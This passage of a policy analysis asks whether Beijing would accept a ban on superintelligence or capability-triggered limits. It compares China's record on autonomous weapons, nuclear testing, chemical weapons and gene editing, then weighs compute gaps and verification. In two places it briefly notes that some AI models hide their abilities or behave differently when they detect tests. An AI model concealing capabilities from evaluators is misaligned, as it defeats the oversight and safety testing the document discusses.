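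In all these texts, officials and editors adopted the scientists' description of the danger but not their proposals for stopping it. TC260 asked for attention and vigilance, and Qiushi did not call for a slowdown. No Chinese official has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, and no government document makes scientific consensus or public support a condition for building more powerful AI. When Gao spoke in Hong Kong, sixteen days after the Qiushi article, his preference for development with a few targeted restrictions was still much closer to Chinese policy than Zeng's wish to slow down.

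## How has China treated earlier limits on dangerous technology?

China has had to decide on limits to other dangerous technologies, though never on a treaty to halt advanced AI. It has accepted a complete ban on chemical weapons, with foreign inspectors, and made it a crime to create gene-edited babies. It says it has stopped testing nuclear weapons, though it has not ratified the treaty that forbids such tests. On autonomous weapons, which use AI, it has supported a ban so narrow that it might not apply to any real weapon.

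### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can choose and attack targets without a human operator. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. In December 2016, China supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, modelled on an earlier one for blinding lasers, according to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law. China's next position paper, in April 2018, omitted this support, but a few days later, on 13 April, its delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban.

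CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) reports that the delegation stressed the ban would be "limited to use only". On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements were compatible, because a ban on use would still let China develop such weapons and keep them ready. A ban on use would also be hard to enforce, since a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

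China also proposed a definition at the 2018 talks, which Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament meetings, recorded at the time. China (2022) used the same five features in a July working paper to describe an "unacceptable" weapon:

1. Lethality. The weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
2. Autonomy. No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
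3. Impossibility of termination. Once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing. It kills and maims whatever the conditions or targets.
5. Evolution. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggested a legal ban on weapons with all five features. Few armies would want such a weapon, because they could not stop it if it turned on their own soldiers. A drone that hunted people all day without supervision would fall outside the ban if it had a working off switch. China would let each country regulate weapons outside the ban, as long as people could suspend them at any time and they complied with the laws of war. It argued that general prohibitions "may undermine the legitimate defense capabilities of countries" and their right to peaceful technology.

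The third and fifth features closely resemble what people fear from superintelligence, a system that nobody can switch off and whose abilities exceed its makers' expectations. Beijing has therefore accepted in principle that states might ban a machine for being unstoppable, at least if it is also a weapon. But any developer would insist that its system had an off switch. China's definition provides no way to check whether the switch would still work, which is the hard question for advanced AI.

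By 2022, China was also asking countries for "self-restraint on research and development activities". Its arms control ambassador, Li Song, had told a review conference in December 2021 that great powers in particular should show restraint in developing AI weapons, according to the South China Morning Post. This went beyond China's 2018 position, but the restraint would be voluntary. For a binding rule, China still preferred the model of the protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids using or transferring the weapons but not developing them.

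In an October 2025 statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature", but did not say what those conditions were. The following month, China's *Working paper* (2025) endorsed further expert discussions and a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns, but did not mention a ban.

Other governments tried to start negotiations in autumn 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for them in a UN committee, five voted against and nine abstained. The five were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026)). Three weeks later, at a Geneva conference that required consensus for every decision, Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate", and the delegates settled for two more years of talks (Arab News'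 *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, blames those two countries for blocking the treaty and does not mention China. Because other countries blocked it first, China did not have to show whether it thought conditions were mature. China has been no keener than the United States on some weaker commitments. For example, both declined to join a declaration on the responsible use of military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

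### Nuclear testing

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It restricts development more than use, because a country that can't test a new warhead has less reason to trust that it will work. This makes the treaty the closest of these precedents to a limit on training AI models.

When China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, it had carried out 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, and the treaty would preserve that gap. Negotiations lasted from January 1994 to August 1996, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The United States and Russia refrained from testing in that period, but China tested six more times, probably to finish a generation of smaller warheads. It was willing to stop while still behind, but only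 once it had the weapons it thought it needed. Xu Zhijun of Huawei made a similar case in 2026 for catching up in AI before worrying about its dangers.

China has signed but never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2010), the government promised to "continue to promote the ratification". The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, an independent project, lists ratification among the steps China should still take. *China plays bigger role in nuclear nonproliferation*, an opinion article from the state broadcaster CGTN, counted five of the 44 that had signed but not ratified, including China and the United States. Russia joined them in 2023 by withdrawing its ratification.

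Outside analysts usually infer that China is waiting for the United States to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the US Senate rejected in 1999. This seems likely, since China would lose leverage by ratifying first and get nothing in return. Meanwhile, each country benefits from the other's moratorium on nuclear testing and could end its own without breaking a treaty in force.

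The treaty is not yet in force, but a worldwide network of stations already monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles. The head of the treaty organisation, Robert Floyd, visited several of these stations and the national data centre in China, according to the CTBTO. China (2021) also supported preparations for on-site inspections, but inspectors cannot demand entry until the treaty is in force. Beijing bargained hard over these inspections in 1996 and obtained a rule that 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve each one.

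In February 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test in June 2020. Li Song, by then ambassador in Vienna, denied it and cited Floyd (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026)). Two weeks later, the Foreign Ministry told Washington to keep to its own moratorium and stop looking for excuses, according to TRT World's *China urges US to honour nuclear test moratorium* (2026). Very small explosions are hard to identify from far away, so without inspections the two governments could argue about the accusation indefinitely.

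China also says it supports a far more ambitious ban. Its delegation told a conference in May 2026 that China "has always stood for the complete prohibition and thorough destruction of nuclear weapons" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I (Nuclear Disarmament)* (2026)). Yet SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimated that China had at least 600 warheads in January 2025, about 100 more than a year earlier. Beijing expects the countries with the largest arsenals to disarm first, so its support for abolition doesn't limit what it builds now. China could similarly endorse an eventual ban on superintelligence without limiting its current AI development.

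China joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 1992, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The treaty is openly unequal, because it recognises only five nuclear-armed states and requires all other members to go without nuclear weapons. Before joining, China had criticised it for years as discriminatory, although China was one of the five. Beijing can evidently accept an unequal rule when it favours China.

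### Human control of nuclear weapons

Xi and President Biden affirmed in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written summaries, so it is better supported than Scott Bessent's November 2026 claim about all military decisions made with AI.

The United States had made the same commitment on its own in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to match it. China had fewer warheads than the United States, but the understanding applied equally to both countries and required neither to give up any weapons. Neither country is known to have wanted a machine that could start a nuclear war without human approval.

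The understanding covers only the final decision to launch. Both countries may still use AI to detect missiles, assess an attack and recommend a response. If a system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had six minutes to decide, a human would technically make the decision, but would base it mostly on the system's output. The understanding also has no means of verification, and one is hard to imagine because neither country would let the other examine its launch procedures.

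### Chemical weapons

China accepted much stricter terms in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. China signed in January 1993 and ratified on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States and four days before the treaty took effect. The two countries' positions also match on the test ban, which neither has ratified.

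Under the treaty, governments declare their relevant chemical plants, and inspectors from an organisation in The Hague visit to check that the declarations are accurate. They have carried out hundreds of inspections in China. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not. The suspected country may hide unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment, but it may not keep the inspectors out.

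Beijing accepted challenge inspections reluctantly. When it ratified the treaty, it declared that other countries must not abuse them and that it would firmly oppose any abuse that endangered its sovereignty and security. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so China has not had to act on that warning. Its acceptance of routine inspections is well tested, but nobody knows whether it would admit foreign inspectors to a secret military site at short notice.

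The ban also suited China unusually well. China declared former production facilities, while the United States and Russia had tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons to destroy. The treaty required Japan to clear up the chemical shells its army had abandoned in China by 1945. Countries that stayed out would lose access to trade in some chemicals, which would have hurt China's growing chemical industry. China also had little need for chemical weapons because it had nuclear ones.

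Biological weapons are a more cautious precedent. The treaty that bans them has no inspectors, and talks on adding some collapsed in 2001 after the United States withdrew its support. In October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs encouraged a working group to agree by consensus on measures to strengthen the treaty, possibly including legally binding ones. China's position leaves room for verification, but the consensus requirement would let any member block it.

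### Gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that a child may pass the change on to later generations. Chinese scientists were among the leaders in this field. In April 2015, a team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou published the first study of gene editing in human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies.

That December, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, co-hosted an international summit in Washington with Britain's Royal Society and two American academies. The organising committee, which included two Chinese scientists, concluded that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients "unless and until" researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The Superintelligence Statement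 similarly sets one condition for scientists and another for the public.

But the 2015 conditions applied only to use, whereas the Superintelligence Statement would forbid development itself. The committee wanted laboratory research to continue, even on human embryos, as long as edited embryos were not used to start a pregnancy. The summit's conclusions were also not binding, and the organisers did not say who would decide when society had reached a consensus. In 2017, a committee of the American academies concluded that clinical trials might be acceptable under strict oversight, and it did not require broad consensus.

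He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, ignored both conditions. In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, He announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. China's health ministry had forbidden such editing in fertility clinics since 2003, but its rules carried no criminal penalty. Investigators found that He had used a forged ethics approval. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan.

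The national legislature then made it a crime, from March 2021, to implant a gene-edited human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases. The legislature did not adopt the summit's conditions, so the ban would remain even if scientists agreed that editing was safe. Laboratory research stayed legal. The ban took effect just over five years after the scientists' appeal at the summit, although the scandal probably did more to bring it about.

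China promised to forbid gene-edited babies without waiting for other countries to do the same. It risked little by acting alone, because a country that allows gene-edited babies gains no obvious military or economic advantage over one that forbids them. Verification depends on hospitals, ethics committees and the police, who failed to stop He Jiankui. The authorities began their investigation after he had made the births public.

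### How far the cases carry over to AI

| Limit | Was China ahead or behind? | Did it bind rivals equally? | How was it verified? | Research or use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, proposed only | Behind the United States in 2018, but advancing | It would, though countries would regulate most weapons themselves | No method proposed | Use, with voluntary restraint in research |
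| Nuclear test ban, signed 1996 | Far behind in tests | Yes, but it preserved their lead | Monitoring stations; no inspections until it is in force | A late stage of development |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Behind in warheads | Yes | Not at all | Use |
| Chemical weapons ban, ratified 1997 | Much smaller programme than the largest powers | Yes, and they had more to destroy | Declarations and inspections | Development, production, possession and use |
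| Criminal ban on implanting edited embryos, 2021 | Among the leaders in research | No, it is a domestic law | Hospitals, ethics committees and police | Use |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that China can accept a strict international ban, but it was easier to write than a treaty on advanced AI would be. It prohibits toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so a factory can legally make a substance for dye or plastic that would be illegal in a weapon. This let China give up the weapons and keep its chemical industry. The safe and dangerous abilities of a general-purpose AI model are harder to separate, because a model that designs medicines may also be able to design a pathogen. China might have to give up a product its economic plans depend on in order to give up the dangerous ability.

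AI would also pose a different problem for inspectors. They can find traces of nerve agent in a factory or measure the shock from an underground explosion. They could also monitor the chips used for a large training run, but once the model is finished, somebody can copy it onto a few drives and run it elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore have to detect a violation before training ended, and would probably need closer access to Chinese data centres than foreigners have ever had to Chinese test sites under the test ban.

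China's earlier limits also followed disasters or clear warnings. Gas had killed soldiers in the First World War, nuclear bombs had destroyed two cities, and the legislature acted on gene editing after He Jiankui's experiment had produced three children. A ban on superintelligence would have to come before the first disaster, when officials who doubted the danger could still reasonably say that nobody had seen it.

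## Would Beijing more readily accept a prohibition or capability triggers?

Beijing came closest to answering this question on 8 December 2026. Amodei had said that he would support "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", though he thought this very unlikely. According to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026), a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, about this. Mao replied that governments must judge "the appropriate level of regulation", promptly improve measures to keep AI from getting out of control, and build a global framework on "broad consensus". She neither accepted nor refused a pause, and her tone was milder than Guo Jiakun's in September.

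The evidence suggests that Beijing would accept capability triggers more readily than a prohibition, provided that China helps to write them, but it may well accept neither. Chinese officials have never had to choose between the two, so the evidence consists of their statements about AI in general, precedents from other technologies, and inferences from China's interests. The inferences are the most numerous but also the weakest.

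### The case for a prohibition

A worldwide prohibition on superintelligence would stop American companies as well as Chinese ones, so it would meet China's stated demand for "equal rules for all countries" better than most proposals. It would also restrict Chinese developers little at first, because nobody is known to have built a superintelligence. They could keep improving their models until they reached the limit, where their American rivals would already have had to stop. This would presumably appeal to a country in second place. The ban on chemical weapons is a precedent, since China accepted it when the United States and Russia had far more to give up.

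The nuclear test ban is a less encouraging precedent. China signed it only after finishing the tests it thought it needed, and has never ratified it. A low limit on AI would put China in a worse position than the test ban did. Under the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted, for example, Chinese companies would have to stop while still behind. American companies would also keep more chips during any ban, and could restart faster if it ended or collapsed.

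A ban enforced through a limit on computing power might also avoid arguments about how to test models. This matters more now that some models hide their abilities during tests, as TC260 warned in September. But the Superintelligence Statement contains no computing limit, so somebody would have to judge whether a project was likely to produce superintelligence, which is harder than testing a finished model.

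Xi's statements about human control can support a ban too. If AI must always remain under human control, and nobody can show that a superintelligence would, then nobody should build one. Zeng Yi has made most of this argument in public, but Xi has not. A government could also conclude that it needs better ways to shut AI down. China took roughly this approach to autonomous weapons when it proposed banning only those that nobody could stop.

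A serious accident could change these calculations. China made it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos a little over two years after He Jiankui announced the first births. By analogy, if a Chinese company lost control of a model and people died, the leadership might quickly impose a domestic ban, though it would not necessarily want foreign inspectors to enforce it.

### What MIRI's quotations support

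MIRI's memo is the best-known collection of Chinese statements on the subject. MIRI selected the statements as an advocate, but it claims only that the government and prominent Chinese figures want "to coordinate on the problem of AI". The quotations support this claim well.

The entries support a ban much less than they support capability triggers. The October 2026 version has thirteen entries, eight of them from officials, official bodies or agreements that China joined. None of the eight includes a call to stop developing more capable AI. Zhang Jun's stop button would be optional, and Xi's agreement with Biden covers only nuclear launches. The only support for a halt in development comes from Zeng, a scientist who signed the 2023 pause letter.

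Xi's and Zhang's remarks about early warning fit capability triggers better than they fit a prohibition. The remarks are statements of policy, but MIRI's readers have to infer for themselves how they lead to a rule that stops a training run.

MIRI has become more careful about this. In the July version, it introduced Xi's words by saying he "warned that AI could escape human control". By October it had removed this gloss and left only the quotation, in which Xi asks for measures to forestall loss of control. It had also added TC260's warning about self-improving AI, which is useful because TC260 writes for Chinese companies and regulators, whereas most of the other official entries come from diplomacy.

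The last entry cites an article by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University about addressing AI's "existential risks". *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (Xiao, 2025) begins with the American columnist Thomas Friedman's comparison of AI cooperation to Soviet-American nuclear arms control. The two superpowers mostly limited their weapons and kept building new ones, so the comparison suggests negotiated limits more than a prohibition.

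### The case for triggers

Chinese officials and standards bodies already write about early warning, grades of risk and emergency response, so they could present a trigger as an extension of their own policy. A May commentary in Beijing Review (2026), a state-run English-language magazine, came close to doing so. It proposed that China and the United States classify risks and test systems together, and establish "clearer safety thresholds" for high-risk applications. This is limited evidence that Beijing would accept a capability trigger, because the proposal concerns how people use AI, groups dangerous systems with deepfakes and the protection of minors, and was written for foreign readers.

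Sun Chenghao, an analyst at Tsinghua rather than an official, takes a similar approach even to nuclear weapons, the one field where the two presidents have already reached an understanding. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reports that he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He would rather have the two countries agree on red lines, add detailed rules for assessing risk, and bring in Britain, France and Russia.

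Development could also continue under a trigger, so Beijing would not have to abandon its plan to spread AI through the economy. China has favoured this kind of limit before. It allowed laboratory research on human embryos to continue when it banned the use of edited embryos to start pregnancies, and it wanted to ban only the use of certain autonomous weapons. This suggests that Beijing would more readily accept a trigger that delays a model's release than one that stops its training. Z.AI has already delayed a release voluntarily.

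The most serious Chinese objection is that Americans might write the thresholds. Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua, argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy". When Anthropic introduced its Mythos model in April 2026, it first gave access to selected institutions. Dong complains that such models are judged mainly by standards that American institutions wrote for American products, and that access depends more on political alliances than on safety records.

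Suppose a treaty barred companies from releasing a model that can hack unless its safeguards survived determined attacks. An American company might pass by keeping the model on its own computers, but a Chinese company that published the weights would always fail, because users can remove the safeguards. The rule would be reasonable on safety grounds, but Chinese negotiators would immediately notice that it would also remove one of the American company's main competitors.

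This objection is compatible with thresholds. Dong wants scientists from China, the United States, Europe and Singapore to decide which abilities to test and what evidence a developer must provide before deployment. Dong accepts that governments would still argue about where to put the red lines. But a threshold that Chinese scientists had helped to set would be harder to dismiss as containment.

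Testing could also expose secrets. An outside tester with full access might copy a model's weights, learn how the company trained it, or find a weakness in software that the Chinese government uses. Dong proposes using cryptography to prove claims about a model without revealing its weights or data. For instance, a company could register a digital fingerprint of its model and later prove that the model with that fingerprint had produced a particular set of answers. Foreign inspectors could check the proof without having a copy of the model.

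Such a proof would not show that the model had performed as well as it could. Dong recognises that models may behave differently when they detect a test, and therefore wants checks to be continuous, independent and jointly designed. Dong also says the methods are at an early stage, so for now a trigger would require more trust than the two governments have.

Capability triggers also face a practical obstacle inside China. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has advised on Chinese AI rules, said in an interview that China's regulation of the most advanced AI does not require regular red-teaming. It depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", as quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. To join a system of triggers, Beijing would have to impose tests that it does not yet require at home, which would be more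 work than signing a ban on something nobody has built.

### How the computing gap cuts both ways

China is well behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia was running about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. They counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the chips could use, then used sales figures to work out which chips Huawei had probably installed.

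This makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

The 7 percent figure compares two sites, not two countries. Chinese companies also use American chips, including smuggled ones. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a report from a semiconductor research firm, estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China, about five times the power capacity of the Horinger buildings. Even so, the national gap is wide. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total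 computing power as Nvidia.

The gap between models is much smaller. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months. But the gap could grow if AI increasingly improves itself, because companies with more chips could run more automated researchers.

A Chinese strategist who expected superintelligence soon would have a good reason to want a prohibition, since China would probably lose a race that depended on computing power. One who thought it was far away would see little to lose by continuing, and might expect Huawei to narrow the gap in the meantime. This second strategist would see a freeze as an American attempt to make a temporary lead permanent, and Simon Goldstein and Salib expect Beijing to refuse any deal that would make that lead permanent. Huawei's Xu Zhijun and several of the experts in Hong Kong sound more like the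 second strategist, and no official is on record expressing the first view.

Under capability triggers, an American company would probably reach a dangerous capability first and have to stop, while its Chinese rivals could continue until they reached the same threshold. This should appeal to Beijing. But if a company could resume only after proving that its model was safe, the American company might also resume first, because it has more researchers and chips to devote to safeguards. This suggests that Beijing would prefer a delay of fixed length, which would end on the same terms for everyone.

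The gap also gives Washington less reason to offer such terms. Amodei argued in September that a longer lead would let American companies slow down without China. An American president who accepted this argument might prefer to lengthen the lead rather than bargain it away.

### Containment, open weights and inspectors

Chinese suspicion of containment would affect either kind of agreement. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Su described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing. This is an analyst's inference, but the reactions of the Global Times and the Foreign Ministry to Amodei's first essay were largely consistent with it.

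In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) makes a more moderate version of the complaint, objecting that Washington has moved from governing AI towards trying to win a race. Xiao still regards safety as one of the few areas where the two countries can cooperate. American policy has since become stricter, and by December Nanos and colleagues wrote that Washington had begun escalating its measures against Chinese access to chips, with more legislation on the way.

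A prohibition enforced by monitoring computing power would be especially hard to separate from those measures. Inspectors would count chips, trace where they went and watch large data centres, and American officials need to do the same to enforce export controls. Beijing would also have to account for the smuggled chips, and it might reasonably fear that Washington would use the inspections to find them and then leave the treaty.

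Open weights are one reason Beijing might accept a prohibition more readily than capability triggers. Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's forum on Xi's speech, describes the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare opportunity to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. A ban on superintelligence would not affect today's open models, but a trigger on release would affect open models most, because a developer cannot recall a model after publishing it. Schaefer adds that Chinese companies may have to keep their best models closed anyway, since training costs are rising and more powerful models are more dangerous to publish. If they do, Beijing will have less reason to resist a trigger.

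The effect on sovereignty depends on what inspectors need to see. China accepts routine visits to its chemical plants but bargained hard to make inspections under the nuclear test ban difficult to approve. Epoch AI has shown that outsiders can learn a fair amount about a Chinese data centre without permission, including whether the fans on its cooling towers are turning. But the 90 percent range for Horinger's computing capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and a satellite image cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers.

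To enforce a limit on training runs, inspectors would need access to every large data centre for as long as it lasted. A capability trigger would require testers at the few companies with the most capable models, plus some way to make sure that no other company had caught up unnoticed. This suggests, again by inference, that Beijing would find triggers less intrusive, unless the testers demanded the models' weights.

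### Three proposals compared

The Superintelligence Statement and the IDAIS tripwires come from groups that include Chinese scientists. The most detailed plan from an American company is Amodei's November essay, which outlines legislation for the United States. It would require companies to assess the risks of new models, submit them to outside testing and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Amodei also wants limits on how quickly AI can build better AI, and a way to pace AI progress overall.

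The plan is closer to a trigger than to a prohibition. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a provision for blocking models that reach "certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The government could block training and internal use as well as release. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, though they could sell the model once it had passed the required tests.

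Lifland works for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. The group's modelling suggests this waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead, and that China therefore has to take part. He wants the United States to pause first, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try to negotiate. If the Communist Party seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

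Amodei's plan contains no such offer. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and lists three chip bills that Amodei supports. For Beijing, the plan amounts to the September proposal with more detail about American law.

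The last column of the table shows what kind of evidence there is about Beijing's view of each issue.

| Issue | Superintelligence Statement | IDAIS tripwires | Amodei's November plan | Evidence about Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule for both countries? | Yes | Yes | No: American law, with chip controls on China | Statement: wants equal rules |
| Who decides where the limit is? | Scientists and the public, not further defined | Governments, with developers or independent experts | American authorities | Inference: wants a share in the drafting |
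| Can development continue? | Yes, short of superintelligence | Up to a threshold; the London version only delays release | Yes, with waits and possible blocks | Statement: innovation is the "first priority" |
| Effect on Chinese open models | None yet | Delays the most dangerous releases | None directly | Statement: Xi supports open source |
| Outside access | Not specified | Audits and testing | Evaluators inside American companies | Precedent: accepts some inspections, resists others |

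Beijing could endorse the Superintelligence Statement with as little sacrifice as it endorses nuclear abolition. Obeying a ban would demand more, because its conditions would give scientists and the public, including foreigners, a say over when Chinese companies could proceed. The Party is unlikely to give up that decision. This is an inference, but it fits how the Party treats most other decisions.

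The IDAIS proposals vary too much to judge together. Beijing could accept the London trigger much more easily than the international audit in the 2024 Beijing statement, since the trigger covers one kind of danger and delays release without stopping training. Chinese and Western scientists also wrote it together, which partly answers Dong's objection. Of the proposals considered here, Beijing would most plausibly accept this one as binding, if Washington accepted it too and Chinese testers assessed Chinese models.

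A version of Amodei's waiting period might also interest Beijing if both countries adopted it and the United States relaxed its chip controls. A fixed number of days is simple and could help the country that is behind catch up. But enforcing it would require finding out how a company's engineers used an unreleased model. Amodei would do this by putting evaluators inside the company, and Beijing seems very unlikely to let American evaluators work inside DeepSeek or Alibaba.

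### Accepting neither

Beijing could also decline both kinds of limit and settle for rules against misuse and a channel for reporting incidents. This outcome has the best support in official statements, including those that followed the White House summit in September. Amodei, the American whom Chinese commentators criticised most that autumn, welcomed the new incident channel in his November essay.

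Chinese analysts have mostly recommended steps of this size. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) doubts that the two countries can easily become partners in AI, but thinks they share a duty not to become "joint contributors to systemic, or even existential, risk". In May, Xiao's centre at Tsinghua, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), recommended exchanges on how to evaluate safety, agreement on terms, and exercises in which officials practise responding to a system failure or a misunderstanding. It also recommended a way to communicate about incidents when nobody is sure who caused them.

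If an AI agent shut down a Chinese port, for example, officials might not know whether criminals, the American military or a malfunction was responsible. A phone call could keep them from retaliating against the wrong people. The centre concedes that such steps "may seem limited" but expects them to build familiarity between experts.

Writers outside mainland China's think tanks have reached similar conclusions. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026), written from the University of Hong Kong, recommends joint risk assessment and coordination against malicious users. In a September column that Jewish World Review carried, Catherine Thorbecke advised against seeking a package deal. She wanted each country to know enough about the other's fears to avoid "reckless acceleration", and wanted the talks kept separate from economic disputes because "Existential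 risks can't become bargaining chips."

Goldstein and Salib would instead use American economic power to get a deal. Thorbecke's approach is better for starting talks, because officials can discuss a runaway agent without first settling a dispute about chips. But it is less likely to produce a halt, because the chip controls are among the things Beijing most wants to change. Beijing would probably demand concessions on them before accepting a limit that hurt its companies.

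Settling for incident channels now would not rule out capability triggers later. To keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, officials would have to decide which abilities made a model too dangerous to share. If Chinese and American evaluators then ran the same tests of whether models can help with pathogens, they would have a named ability and an agreed test, two of the elements missing from China's own proposals. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) also favours practical cooperation alongside competition. A prohibition on superintelligence is harder to approach in stages, which is another reason to think Beijing would accept triggers first.

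The two governments could just as easily stop at the incident channel. After the Geneva meeting in 2024, they held no official dialogue on AI for more than two years. In a May 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer argued that there would never be a good time for this diplomacy but that 2026 was much better than 2024. The talks have since resumed, but neither government has proposed a threshold.
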